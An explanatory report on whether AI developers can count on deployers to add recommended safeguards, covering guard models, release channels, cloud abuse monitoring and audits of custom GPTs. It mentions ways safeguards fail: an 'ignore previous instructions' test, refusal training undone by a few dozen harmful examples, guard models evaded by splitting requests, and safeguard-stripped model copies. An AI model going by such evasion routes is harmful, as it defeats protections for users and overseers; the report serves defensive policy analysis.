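# How far AI developers can rely on deployers to adopt recommended safeguards

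## What do AI developers ask deployers to do?

Deployer safeguards are protections that a company or individual adds when using someone else's AI model. They include filters, logs, user identity checks, and human review of the model's output. The developer, which is the organisation that trained the model, usually recommends a set of safeguards and sometimes requires a few. It can protect the model itself before release, but it cannot foresee every product that others will build on the model, and often it cannot observe those products.

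Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It can't afford to train a large language model from scratch, so it builds on one that an AI company has already trained. The AI company is the developer, and the shop is the deployer. If the shop pays another company to run the model on that company's servers, that company is the host. If the shop pays a contractor to train the model further on old support emails, the contractor is a modifier, and the resulting model is not quite the one the developer tested. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a shop with its own hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and change), retrain it and run it without a host. The industry uses these terms more loosely. OpenAI's documents often use "developer" for a company like the shop, because it develops an application.

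### Protections inside the model and around it

A built-in safeguard is part of the model, so deployers get it with the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, surveys the main methods. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI used both methods for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it filtered harmful text out of the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and designed the models to follow its safety policies by default. It also trained them to rank instructions by source. If a shop uses the model as a customer assistant, for example, the shop's instructions outrank the customer's, so the assistant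 should keep following the shop's rules even if a customer tells it to forget them.

Both methods have known weaknesses. A model can regain knowledge that a developer filtered out if someone supplies it in a prompt or through further training, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo refusal training.

Built-in safeguards also do little about risks that come from the deployer's own business. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still reveal another customer's delivery address if a shop's software gives it the order file and nothing checks who is asking. Only the shop can add that check, which would be an external safeguard, meaning one that runs outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum wrote its survey mainly about developers' own practice, but it adds that some of the external measures, such as classifiers and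 the monitoring of end users, may also suit companies further down the supply chain.

### What the shop might add

Developers may recommend a fairly long list of external safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that use its models through its programming interface (API), covers most of them.

The first recommended safeguard is a filter, which checks the user's message before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, or both. OpenAI offers one for free and can return scores for the request and the answer in the same API call that generates the answer. The scores don't block anything by themselves, so the deployer has to decide which categories of harm matter to it and write the code that acts on the scores.

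System instructions are standing text that the shop places before every conversation, telling the model to discuss orders and returns, stay polite and give no medical advice. They cost almost nothing, but the model may not always follow them, so OpenAI advises customers to try to break their own product before release, for instance by telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions. The shop can also set firmer limits by capping the length of messages, replacing free text with a menu, or having the software pick the best existing help article instead of letting the model write a new answer. This last option greatly reduces the risk, but leaves much less reason to use a language model.

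OpenAI asks deployers to make users log in, and says that requiring a credit card or identity document lowers the risk further. Separate guidance applies to services for minors. These checks would be much more work for a free public chatbot than for a shop, which already has accounts and payment details for most of its customers.

Logging means keeping requests and answers so that someone can review them later. The Frontier Model Forum considers logs a cheap way to find patterns that live filters miss, but warns that they raise serious privacy concerns. OpenAI also recommends a smaller measure, in which deployers label every request with a "safety identifier", a scrambled code for each customer. This lets OpenAI trace abuse to one person without learning their name.

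Limits on tools matter once the assistant can act as well as talk. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The Frontier Model Forum describes restrictions including isolated environments with little network access, caps on the rate of requests, database access based on the user's own permissions, and human approval before the model runs code. The shop might let its assistant look up only the logged-in customer's orders, issue small refunds without approval, and pass larger ones to an employee.

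That employee provides human approval, which OpenAI recommends "wherever possible" and considers especially important in high-stakes fields and for computer code. The reviewer should also have the source material, such as the original notes when checking a summary. If deployers followed this advice literally, a person would have to approve every reply about a late parcel, and the shop would save nothing. A sensible deployer will reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, though this is an interpretation of the advice, which does not state that limit.

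Deployers have two further duties for as long as the product runs. The first is to give customers an easy way to report faults and to have a person read the reports. Deployers should also pass serious cases to the developer, who may be seeing the same abuse elsewhere. The second is to keep protections up to date, because attackers keep finding new ways around them. Some updates arrive automatically when the model runs on the developer's own service, but a deployer using a downloaded model has to notice that a better version or filter exists and install it.

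### How a guard model works

A guard model is a separate model that reads requests or answers and labels those that break a policy. It is among the more demanding external safeguards, and developers now give some away. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss trained for this job, in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which it prepared with ROOST, a maker of open-source safety tools, sets out the procedure. In the shop it would run roughly like this:

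1. The shop writes a policy. The guide recommends four parts: instructions on how to respond, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. Early tests favoured a length of 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI advises against hedges such as "generally", which lead to confusion and false alarms.
2. A customer writes to the assistant. Before the message goes any further, the shop's software sends the guard model two things together: the policy, in the slot for system instructions, and the customer's message, in the slot for user text.
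3. The guard model works through the policy in a reasoning text that it keeps apart from its final output, then returns a label. The label can be a bare 0 or 1, or a small structured record with the rule that the message broke and a sentence of explanation.
4. The shop's software reads the label and acts on it. It can let the message through, block it, or put it in a queue for an employee. It can then run the same check on the assistant's answer.

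The guide includes a sample anti-spam policy that would suit a shop. It allows a request to fix an order as ordinary business support. A message that warns of a locked account and asks for the password counts as fraud and is labeled for the software to escalate.

The protection depends on step 4. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that deployers decide "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions. A deployer could install the model, collect its labels and never block a message.

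Older filters learn the boundary between safe and unsafe from thousands of examples sorted by people, without being given the written policy. Changing the policy therefore means training the filter again, whereas a shop using gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit a text. But gpt-oss-safeguard is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its own services, OpenAI runs small, fast filters over everything and sends only the relevant part to Safety Reasoner, its internal counterpart of gpt-oss-safeguard. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches. Few shops would accept that much overhead to protect a returns assistant.

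Accuracy is harder to judge from the published figures. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies at once and scored a point only if it got every one right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5-thinking and 32.5% for the gpt-oss model that OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from. OpenAI's internal tool scored 52.2%, so a deployer that follows the recommendation in full still gets a somewhat weaker check than the one OpenAI runs for itself. Because the scoring is so strict, these numbers do not mean that the guard model misjudges half of all messages under a single policy. The Frontier Model Forum points out that users can also evade guard models of this general type by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several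 accounts.

### Why gpt-oss has a model card and not a system card

OpenAI's own services add filters, monitoring and account controls to a model, but someone who downloads gpt-oss gets the model without them. OpenAI acknowledged this at release, writing that in some contexts deployers "will need to implement extra safeguards in order to replicate the system-level protections" of its API and products. This statement does not specify the contexts or require deployers to add the safeguards.

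OpenAI called the document it published with gpt-oss a "model card", which describes a model and its recommended use. For models on its own services, it publishes "system cards", which also cover the protections around the model. OpenAI chose the different name because gpt-oss would be used in many systems, and the people who build and maintain those systems would make their own decisions about safety. It also acknowledged that once the weights are released, a determined attacker can train away the models' refusals, and OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. It therefore tested worst-case versions of the models before release.

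OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends using the open-weight guard model to label content and advises against using it to chat with the public. The report still includes safety tests of the model as a chatbot, because anyone could use it that way. OpenAI evidently did not assume that deployers would follow its recommendation.

Amazon set mandatory conditions in the licence for Ergo, a large open-weight model for programming and office tasks that it released on December 1, 2026. The announcement from Amazon (2026) presents open weights as a way for customers to gain control of their AI. According to *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the licence requires anyone who uses Ergo for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law to provide human oversight, testing and notices to end users. It also forbids deliberately circumventing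 the model's safeguards. These terms are narrower than OpenAI's broad statement about gpt-oss, but that statement was voluntary. The rule on consequential decisions would cover a tool that ranks a shop's job applicants, but probably not the shop's delivery assistant. A day after the release, however, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

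### Four strengths of request

These examples differ in what happens when the shop does nothing, and most of the question of reliance turns on that difference.

Advice is the weakest kind of request. Most of OpenAI's guide to best practices is advice, and the company explicitly marks safety identifiers as recommended but not required. A deployer that ignores advice keeps its access, and the developer may never raise the issue.

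A default that deployers can switch off is stronger, because a deployer that does nothing keeps the safeguard. Suppose the shop's host filters every message unless the shop turns the filter off. A shop that never opens the settings page keeps the filter, though one that finds it a nuisance can turn it off in a minute. The refusals in gpt-oss are like a default in that they stay in place unless a deployer removes them, although removing them takes further training, not just a change of settings.

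A contractual duty makes the safeguard a condition of use. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) effective from November 12 applies to businesses that use its Claude models directly or through cloud providers and resellers, and to the end users of their products. It contains prohibitions for everyone, requirements for uses that carry a higher risk of harm to individuals, and guidelines for cases such as consumer chatbots and products for minors. The shop's assistant is a consumer chatbot, so those guidelines cover it. Anthropic monitors use and can warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers who circumvent its safeguards may also lose access. Whatever their legal force, such terms protect people only if the deployer complies or someone notices that it has not.

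In the strongest form, the developer runs the control itself, so the deployer doesn't decide whether to adopt it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes one such control, introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts incoming requests by risk. If a customer organisation repeatedly exceeds a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends that organisation's access to the model. It can also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or permanently block an individual end user. The restrictions on individual users concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they don't cover refund fraud or leaked addresses.

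Even this control works better with the shop's help. If the shop sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block the one customer who asks about pathogens. Otherwise, OpenAI can only act against the whole organisation, and every customer could lose the assistant. The shop is also responsible for stopping a blocked customer from opening a new account.

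## Who controls the safeguards in each release channel?

OpenAI can cut off an organisation that keeps sending dangerous requests, because those requests reach OpenAI's own servers. It cannot cut off someone who has downloaded gpt-oss. This control depends on the release channel, the route by which a model reaches deployers. The four main channels are the developer's own service, a cloud platform, an independent host and downloaded weights.

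Cloud platforms need two columns in the table below, because a developer sometimes runs its own model inside a partner's cloud and sometimes hands the model over for the partner to run. Customer documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) imply roughly this division of powers:

| Power | Developer's own service | Cloud platform, developer runs the model | Cloud platform, cloud company runs the model | Independent host | Downloaded weights |
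|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See requests | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer | Cloud company and deployer; developer for a few models | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Run or switch off filters | Developer keeps its own checks on; deployer controls optional filters | Same as developer's own service | Cloud company keeps its abuse detection on; deployer controls optional filters | Host controls its own filters; deployer can add more | Deployer |
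| Change system instructions | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer; host could insert text | Deployer |
| Retrain the model | Deployer, if the developer offers a training service | Deployer, if the developer offers a training service | Deployer, if the cloud company offers training for that model | Host, or anyone who downloads the weights | Anyone |
| Suspend a deployer | Developer | Developer, and probably the cloud company | Cloud company | Host | Nobody |
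| Correct or withdraw the model | Developer | Developer | Cloud company sets retirement dates; developer supplies new versions | Host decides whether to update | Deployer decides whether to update |

In every channel, the deployer can also block its own users. The entries for independent hosts describe what a company can do once it runs a model on its own machines, but what a particular host does depends on its terms.

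### Which controls already exist

A company may have the power to run a safeguard but lack the technology. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways of governing a model while it is in use. Six monitor use, seven check that the monitoring evidence is trustworthy, and seven restrict what the model or the customer can do. Ansari used documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS to rate each one by whether a major provider already had the underlying technology in production.

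Fifteen of the twenty passed that test, including customer identification, output filters, rate limits and account suspension. Two more could pass within two or three years, and another two need longer research. Only one, governing AI by measuring the energy each request uses, was speculative. These are largely one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

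The ratings show what providers could do, not how many deployers have turned on any safeguards. They also depend on who is trying to get around the control. Ansari considered four possible adversaries (the developer, the deployer, the end user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it) at three levels of capability, or twelve cases in all. Output filtering was adequate in two cases, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A shop is a much easier case because it has little reason to get around the safeguards, though it may well neglect them.

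### The developer's own service

This channel includes finished chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and the API on which other companies build products. A finished chatbot has no separate deployer, so the developer writes the system instructions and runs all the safeguards. With the API, the deployer writes the instructions and decides what to build around the model, while the developer keeps most of the other powers.

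The developer's computers have to process every request, but its staff may not be able to read it a week later. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep API prompts and answers by default, except for a few highly capable models for which it requires 30 days of storage. Customers can also ask for zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores neither after it returns the answer. If its automated systems flag a conversation for suspected abuse, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. Ansari reports that OpenAI, by default, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and that customers can apply to have their content left out.

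Filters vary at least as much. Anthropic runs its own filters on its servers and reveals little about how they work. When they stop an answer, the shop's software receives a signal that it can act on. OpenAI's free filter runs only when the customer calls it, although OpenAI's separate risk checks run anyway. Google lets customers who use its Gemini models through its cloud choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four categories: hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. They cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material or personal data. A deployer may therefore be able to switch off one filter in a service but be unable to change another.

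Rate limits are a cruder control because they affect a busy shop on a sale day as much as a fraudster, but they restrict how much harm a new account can do before someone notices. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute and its highest standard tier allows 4,000, according to documents that Ansari collected in May 2026.

The developer has less control over tools. Of the four providers that Ansari compared, only OpenAI supplied a ready-made isolated environment for agents to run code in. The other three mostly gave customers guidance on building their own. Even a perfect isolated environment would not limit the size of the refunds that the shop's assistant may issue, because the refund function belongs to the shop.

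This channel's greatest strength is correction, because the developer can fix a faulty filter for every customer at once. The developer can also retire a model. OpenAI normally emails customers first and gives them time to switch to another model.

### What the voting test reveals about channels

A finished chatbot can have safeguards that the API lacks, even when the same company runs both. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test that asked several chatbots voting questions and found answers that could mislead voters. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The testers said they had got similar results on the web interface.

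Anthropic's explanation plausibly describes how these products work. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar protection in ChatGPT. The nonprofit Democracy Works compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials, and OpenAI brings that information into the chatbot. A company that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's API may not get the same information.

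In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others put common voting questions to five models through their developer interfaces (APIs) and rated half of the answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* lists among the errors an answer from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians can vote by text message. Writing in the Las Vegas Sun, the organisers acknowledged that the APIs don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but said they tested them because other companies' AI services rely on them. The 2024 error rates don't measure how accurate current models are, but a test through the API still approximates what people will see in a deployer's product if the deployer adds nothing.

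If the testers' account of the 2026 results is right, the choice of interface does not explain most of Claude's errors. These questions may not have triggered the web safeguards, or the safeguards may have been triggered and not helped. Similar results on the web chatbot and the API don't show which happened. They also don't show that the two are equally safe in general, because accurate polling dates depend on fresh information, while blocking fraud or weapons advice depends on refusals and filters. Both interfaces are also part of the developer's own service, so the results can't be extended to models on a cloud platform or an independent host.

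Anthropic's reply may be more informative than the error rates, because it implies that some of Claude's protections are part of the chatbot and that companies building on the API don't automatically get them. To measure how much those protections matter, a tester would have to ask the same model the same questions on the same day, with and without them.

### Cloud platforms that run the model themselves

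Many companies prefer to rent a model through the cloud provider that already holds their data. AWS offers models from several developers through its Amazon Bedrock service. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts that hold these models, and the developers have no access to those accounts.

AWS also decides how closely to monitor. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, what it stores depends on the model:

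- For most OpenAI models, it keeps traffic that its classifiers flag for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can request zero data retention.
- For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. Some enterprise customers are exempt until the end of 2026.
- For OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, the storage rule for OpenAI models does not apply.

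AWS does not share the stored text with the models' developers, so OpenAI can't inspect a suspicious conversation on Bedrock even when AWS has kept a copy. At most, OpenAI might learn about broad patterns, since an earlier version of the AWS page mentioned sharing anonymised classifier statistics with developers. AWS also decides whether to act. It may email the customer for an explanation, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

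AWS calls its checks on stored traffic "offline" abuse detection, which suggests that they run separately from the live request. They can identify a customer who asks for phishing emails every day, but they probably won't stop the first email. Live protection is mostly up to the deployer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* describes its content safeguards as configurable, and AWS tells customers they "can implement" additional checks on what users send. If the shop configures nothing, it has the model's own refusals and AWS's background monitoring. AWS may still block a request if an image in it appears to show child sexual abuse.

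Microsoft sells a comparable filter, Azure AI Content Safety. According to *Beyond the Prompt, Part 5* (2026), a comparison of the big clouds by the software firm NimblePros, the filter returns a severity score, and the customer's team still has to decide what its product does with that score. Like a guard model's labels, the score has no effect unless someone acts on it.

The cloud company also stands in for the developer when customers retrain models. Bedrock lets customers train some models further, and AWS has said it may run its classifiers on the resulting models too. It may also test training jobs automatically, and it can charge the customer for a failed job if the model's responses conflict with the developer's licence. These checks matter because, as Ansari points out, retraining can remove a model's built-in protections, while the platform's controls can survive.

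Google's monitoring depends partly on the customer's contract. For most of its own models, Google screens for abuse automatically and may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and have staff read them, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. But customers on a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this prompt logging by default. These agreements are usually for larger companies, so a small business on the standard online terms may face more scrutiny than a multinational using the same model.

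### Two ways to use Claude on Google's cloud

Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude that look alike to customers but are managed by different companies. The older version is "Google managed". In October 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the general availability of a second, "Anthropic managed" version. Both run on Google's infrastructure. Customers of the new version still sign in with Google credentials and, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, receive a single Google invoice.

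In the Google-managed version, Google operates the service. It sets the rate limits, handles the data and decides when to retire each model, on dates that can differ from Anthropic's. If Anthropic retired a flawed model on its own API, Google's customers might therefore still have it for a while, unless the two companies agreed otherwise. For ordinary Claude models, customers also decide whether to keep logs, a safeguard that Anthropic could apply itself on its own service. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs to understand their own activity and investigate possible misuse. Customers use a Google logging service to record prompts and answers.

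In the Anthropic-managed version, Anthropic runs the Claude API inside Google's cloud, processes the data, and applies the same retention policy as on its own service, which lets it keep flagged conversations. Google presumably keeps some power to cut customers off, since they reach the service through their Google accounts.

A programmer can move the shop's assistant from Anthropic's version to Google's with a fairly small edit. According to Anthropic, the program must load a different client and perhaps use slightly different model names, but most of the code that sends messages stays the same. The shop would lose some features, including Anthropic's code execution and file storage. It might switch for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping its data within Google's systems. Switching would also change who can investigate a fraudulent customer, and the shop may not have considered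 that.

Claude is similarly available in two ways on AWS. AWS processes the data on Bedrock, while Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic is also the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. The name of the cloud therefore doesn't reliably show who monitors use. Public documents sometimes leave this unclear too. When OpenAI's models entered a private preview on Google Cloud in October 2026, neither company stated who operated the servers day to day, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

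Anthropic has kept more oversight of its most capable models, even where a partner runs them. Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for the Claude Fable and Mythos models, although some approved projects can get an exemption. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it requires customers to enable sharing of this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement that retained data on Google's platform stays within the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs inside Google's cloud. Google says that model providers deploy their own investigative tools, but neither company explains the arrangement in detail.

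A developer can thus negotiate visibility into a partner's service when it considers a model risky enough. The shop's assistant would probably not benefit, because a shop is more likely to choose a cheaper model such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Google's stricter rules cover only for customers in a special cybersecurity programme. The details also change quickly. The documents Ansari collected in May listed a 60-day storage period for these advanced models, and Google now lists 30 days.

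### Independent hosts and downloaded weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, put it on rented servers and sell access to it. OpenAI says in its help article on gpt-oss that it does not offer the models on its own API, and that they run on infrastructure the customer controls or through hosting providers. OpenAI receives none of the data unless the customer shares it or uses one of its "managed hosting partners". It provides no technical support for models on other companies' servers.

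An independent host therefore has much the same powers as AWS has on Bedrock, but it may have no working relationship with the developer. It can choose which messages to filter, if any, and how long to keep logs. OpenAI's licence permits hosts to modify and redistribute gpt-oss, subject to a usage policy. A host could retrain the model and sell the altered version under a familiar name.

The shop would struggle to detect such a swap because it sees only the answers. Ansari's taxonomy includes two technologies that could help. The first is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that can produce signed evidence of which software is running inside it. Cloud companies already sell this hardware, but none of the four providers Ansari studied offered such evidence through its model API, so he judged the method two or three years from practical use. The second is a mathematical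 proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which he placed roughly five to ten years away. For now, a shop that uses an independent host largely has to trust what the host says it is running.

With downloaded weights, the shop runs the model on its own machines or on rented servers it controls. It has every power in the table except stopping other people from using the model. The shop can write new instructions, install a guard model, retrain gpt-oss or ignore a corrected version from OpenAI. OpenAI's help article offers a form for reporting content that breaks its policies, but a report would not let OpenAI switch off the shop's copy.

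Ansari's finding that fifteen of twenty mechanisms are ready does not apply to this channel, because the ratings come from large commercial services. Ansari treats models on local hardware as a gap in the ratings' coverage. Many of the same tools exist for downloaded models. The shop could limit each customer to 20 messages an hour or check every answer with gpt-oss-safeguard, but if it does neither, no one else can do so for it.

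### One harmful request in four channels

Suppose someone with a customer account asks the shop's assistant to write an email in the shop's name, telling the recipient that their account is locked and asking them to reply with their password. The model fails to refuse, and the shop has not added its own filter, which could have stopped the request in any of the four channels.

If the shop uses Claude through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic's filters may still block the answer. If the filters flag the conversation, Anthropic can keep it as evidence and warn or suspend the shop. Anthropic may not know which customer sent the request, because it deals with the shop's account. The shop would have to find the fraudster in its own records, if it kept any.

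On a cloud platform, the outcome depends on who operates the model. In the Anthropic-managed version on Google's cloud, Anthropic can step in as before. On Bedrock with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AWS may detect the abuse automatically and email the shop, but AWS does not list this model among those whose text it stores, so there may be no transcript to examine. Anthropic would probably never hear of the request. In the Google-managed version, the shop would have the protection of Google Cloud's Model Armor, a product that guards against attacks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), only if it had connected it beforehand.

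If the shop uses gpt-oss through an independent host, the host can block the answer or close the shop's account, but only if it runs a filter or reviews its logs. OpenAI would normally not be involved. If the shop runs gpt-oss itself, nobody outside the shop sees the request, and the fraudster gets the email. The victim could report the email to OpenAI, but is unlikely to know which model wrote it.

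The channels would differ much less if the fraudster asked for another customer's delivery address. In every channel, the shop would have to check whose order it is, because Anthropic, Google, AWS and an independent host don't know.

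## How many deployers adopt recommended safeguards?

No one appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of deployers that use the safeguards developers recommend. One detailed study asked people who build AI products what they do, and several audits of chatbots in OpenAI's store found that many broke OpenAI's rules. These violations are only indirect evidence of whether deployers use the recommended safeguards.

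### What a good measurement would need

To find out how many online shops filter their customers' messages, as OpenAI advises, researchers would first need a list of the shops that use OpenAI's models to draw a fair sample from. They would also have to define the safeguard precisely, because a shop with a guard model and a shop with one cautious sentence in its system instructions can both truthfully claim to have guardrails. Finally, they would have to confirm that the filter is running, for example by checking each shop's settings and logs.

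An outsider can rarely do all of this. A shop doesn't have to reveal which model its assistant uses. If the assistant refuses a test message, the cause could be the model, the shop's filter or the developer's own filter. The companies that run the service have much better information. OpenAI can see which customers call its free filter, and AWS can see which accounts have set up its content safeguards. Either could publish a percentage without naming any customer, but neither seems to have done so.

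Protection depends on coverage, the share of harmful requests that pass through deployments where the safeguard is running. Even an exact count of deployers would not measure this, because people use some products more heavily than others. For example, nine shops with a filter might each receive 10 harmful requests a month, while one companion app without a filter receives 910. Nine out of ten deployers have adopted the filter, but it checks only 90 of 1,000 harmful requests, so coverage is 9%.

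Chatbot use can be very uneven. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) counted 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's store in January 2026. About 86% had fewer than 100 conversations each, while 15 had at least 100,000 each.

### What people who build AI products report

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what deployers do. The paper's term "downstream developers" covers deployers and modifiers.

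The researchers first held hour-long interviews with 13 of the 667 Hugging Face users they had contacted and with five people they knew. They dropped two unhelpful interviews, leaving 16. They then used the answers to design a survey, which they ran on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Of 130 recruits, 86 remained after the researchers removed those who had no relevant experience, described their project unconvincingly or failed an attention check. Finally, they sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI.

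This is useful evidence about habits, but we can't estimate an adoption rate from it. The researchers had no list of deployers to sample from and relied on self-reports, as they acknowledge. About half of the survey respondents had built five or fewer AI projects, and only 9% described a system whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage. People who agreed to an hour-long interview about AI safety may also do more about it than those who ignored the invitation.

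The difference between the survey's concern and practice scores does not measure a gap between worry and action, because the two scales have different lengths and measure different things. Respondents rated how important each concern was from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important), and the averages ranged from 4.21 to 4.56. They rated how often they followed each practice from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), and the averages ranged from 2.86 to 3.25. A 3 on the practice scale is a fairly good score, since it means that the respondent follows the practice regularly.

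A larger problem is which practices the survey included:

| Practice | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 16) | Survey average (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluate the model's safety | 14 | 3.07 |
| Keep clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
| Follow security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| Collect users' feedback on safety | 9 | 2.86 |
| Rely on companies to follow safety practice | 8 | Not asked |
| Filter inputs and outputs | 7 | Not asked |
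| Monitor inputs and outputs | 7 | Not asked |

To keep the survey short, Gao and colleagues included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Filtering and monitoring, two of the safeguards developers recommend most, each fell one person short. (Reliance on companies reached exactly half, but the survey left it out too.)

Seven of the 16 interviewees mentioned filters, but we can't conclude that 44% of deployers filter, because the interviewers asked open questions about whole projects and someone could run a filter without mentioning it. The filters they mentioned varied a lot. One interviewee checked the model's answers with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, while another used simple search patterns to remove private data from the text.

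The survey's respondents tested their models more often for bad behaviour, such as offensive or unreliable answers (3.22), than for misuse (2.94). 27% never tested for misuse or did so only when necessary, compared with 16% for bad behaviour. Some of the testing was also cursory. One interviewee's team picked a few questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. About 13% of respondents never collected users' feedback on safety, although giving users an easy way to report faults is one of OpenAI's less demanding recommendations.

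Half of the cases in the incident database (440) involved an unreliable model, 283 involved harmful, biased or inappropriate output, 270 involved irresponsible or unintended use, and 242 involved malicious use. Some cases fall into more than one category. The misuse figures suggest that builders who give misuse a low priority are making a mistake. The figures don't show how common safeguards are, because the database leaves out products that caused no reported harm, and the researchers classified the type of failure, not the protections in place.

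### When each side counts on the other

The eight interviewees who relied on companies often trusted the reputation of the model's supplier. OpenAI left part of the protection of gpt-oss to deployers. Both positions are understandable, but safeguards can be missed when deployers and developers each rely on the other to provide them.

The owner of the shop in the earlier examples might assume that a famous AI company has already dealt with fraud, while the AI company assumes that the shop will filter customers' messages because it knows its customers and its business. A fraudster's request then reaches the model unfiltered, though neither company knowingly decided to go without a filter.

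The interviews don't show how often this happens. A deployer can rely on the developer to train the model to refuse and still run a filter, and Gao and colleagues do not report how many of the eight added no safeguards of their own. Relying on the developer is also sensible for built-in safeguards, though not for checks such as which orders a customer may see.

### Audits of chatbots in OpenAI's store

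The same problem appears in OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can publish a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that its creator has set up with written instructions, and sometimes documents or connections to other services, without retraining the model. The creator is a deployer on the developer's own service. OpenAI forbids certain uses and reviews each GPT before publication, using both software and people.

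Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom GPTs against three of those rules, which forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, academic dishonesty or compromising other people's privacy. They found the GPTs by searching for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that suited the GPT's description and invited it to break the rule. Software entered these on ChatGPT's website, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In a check on 40 answers, its verdicts matched a person's 97.5% of the time.

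A GPT failed if it gave even one bad answer, and 58.7% failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for the romantic group, about two thirds for the academic group and 7.4% for the cybersecurity group. The overall figure depends heavily on the search terms, so it is not an estimate for the whole store. A search for "girlfriend", for example, will mostly find GPTs whose purpose breaks the rule.

The researchers also put the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and got usable results for 688 of the 782 sets. The custom GPT had failed on 382 of these, and GPT-4 without customisation failed on 348 of the same 382, or 91%. In most cases, then, the underlying model would already write the student's essay, and the creator had neither removed a protection nor added one that stopped it. OpenAI's rule made the creator responsible for behaviour that OpenAI's own model showed without customisation.

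Some creators broke the rules on purpose. Several romantic GPTs acted as a partner or included links advertising similar chatbots elsewhere, while the plain models did neither.

Rodriguez and colleagues sent their evidence to OpenAI, which replied after five days and asked them to report each GPT through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store. Writing the requests and judging the answers cost $10.06 in fees for the whole study. OpenAI could repeat such an audit every week for very little money, so cost is a poor explanation for the lack of regular figures. The failure rates are probably out of date because they come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

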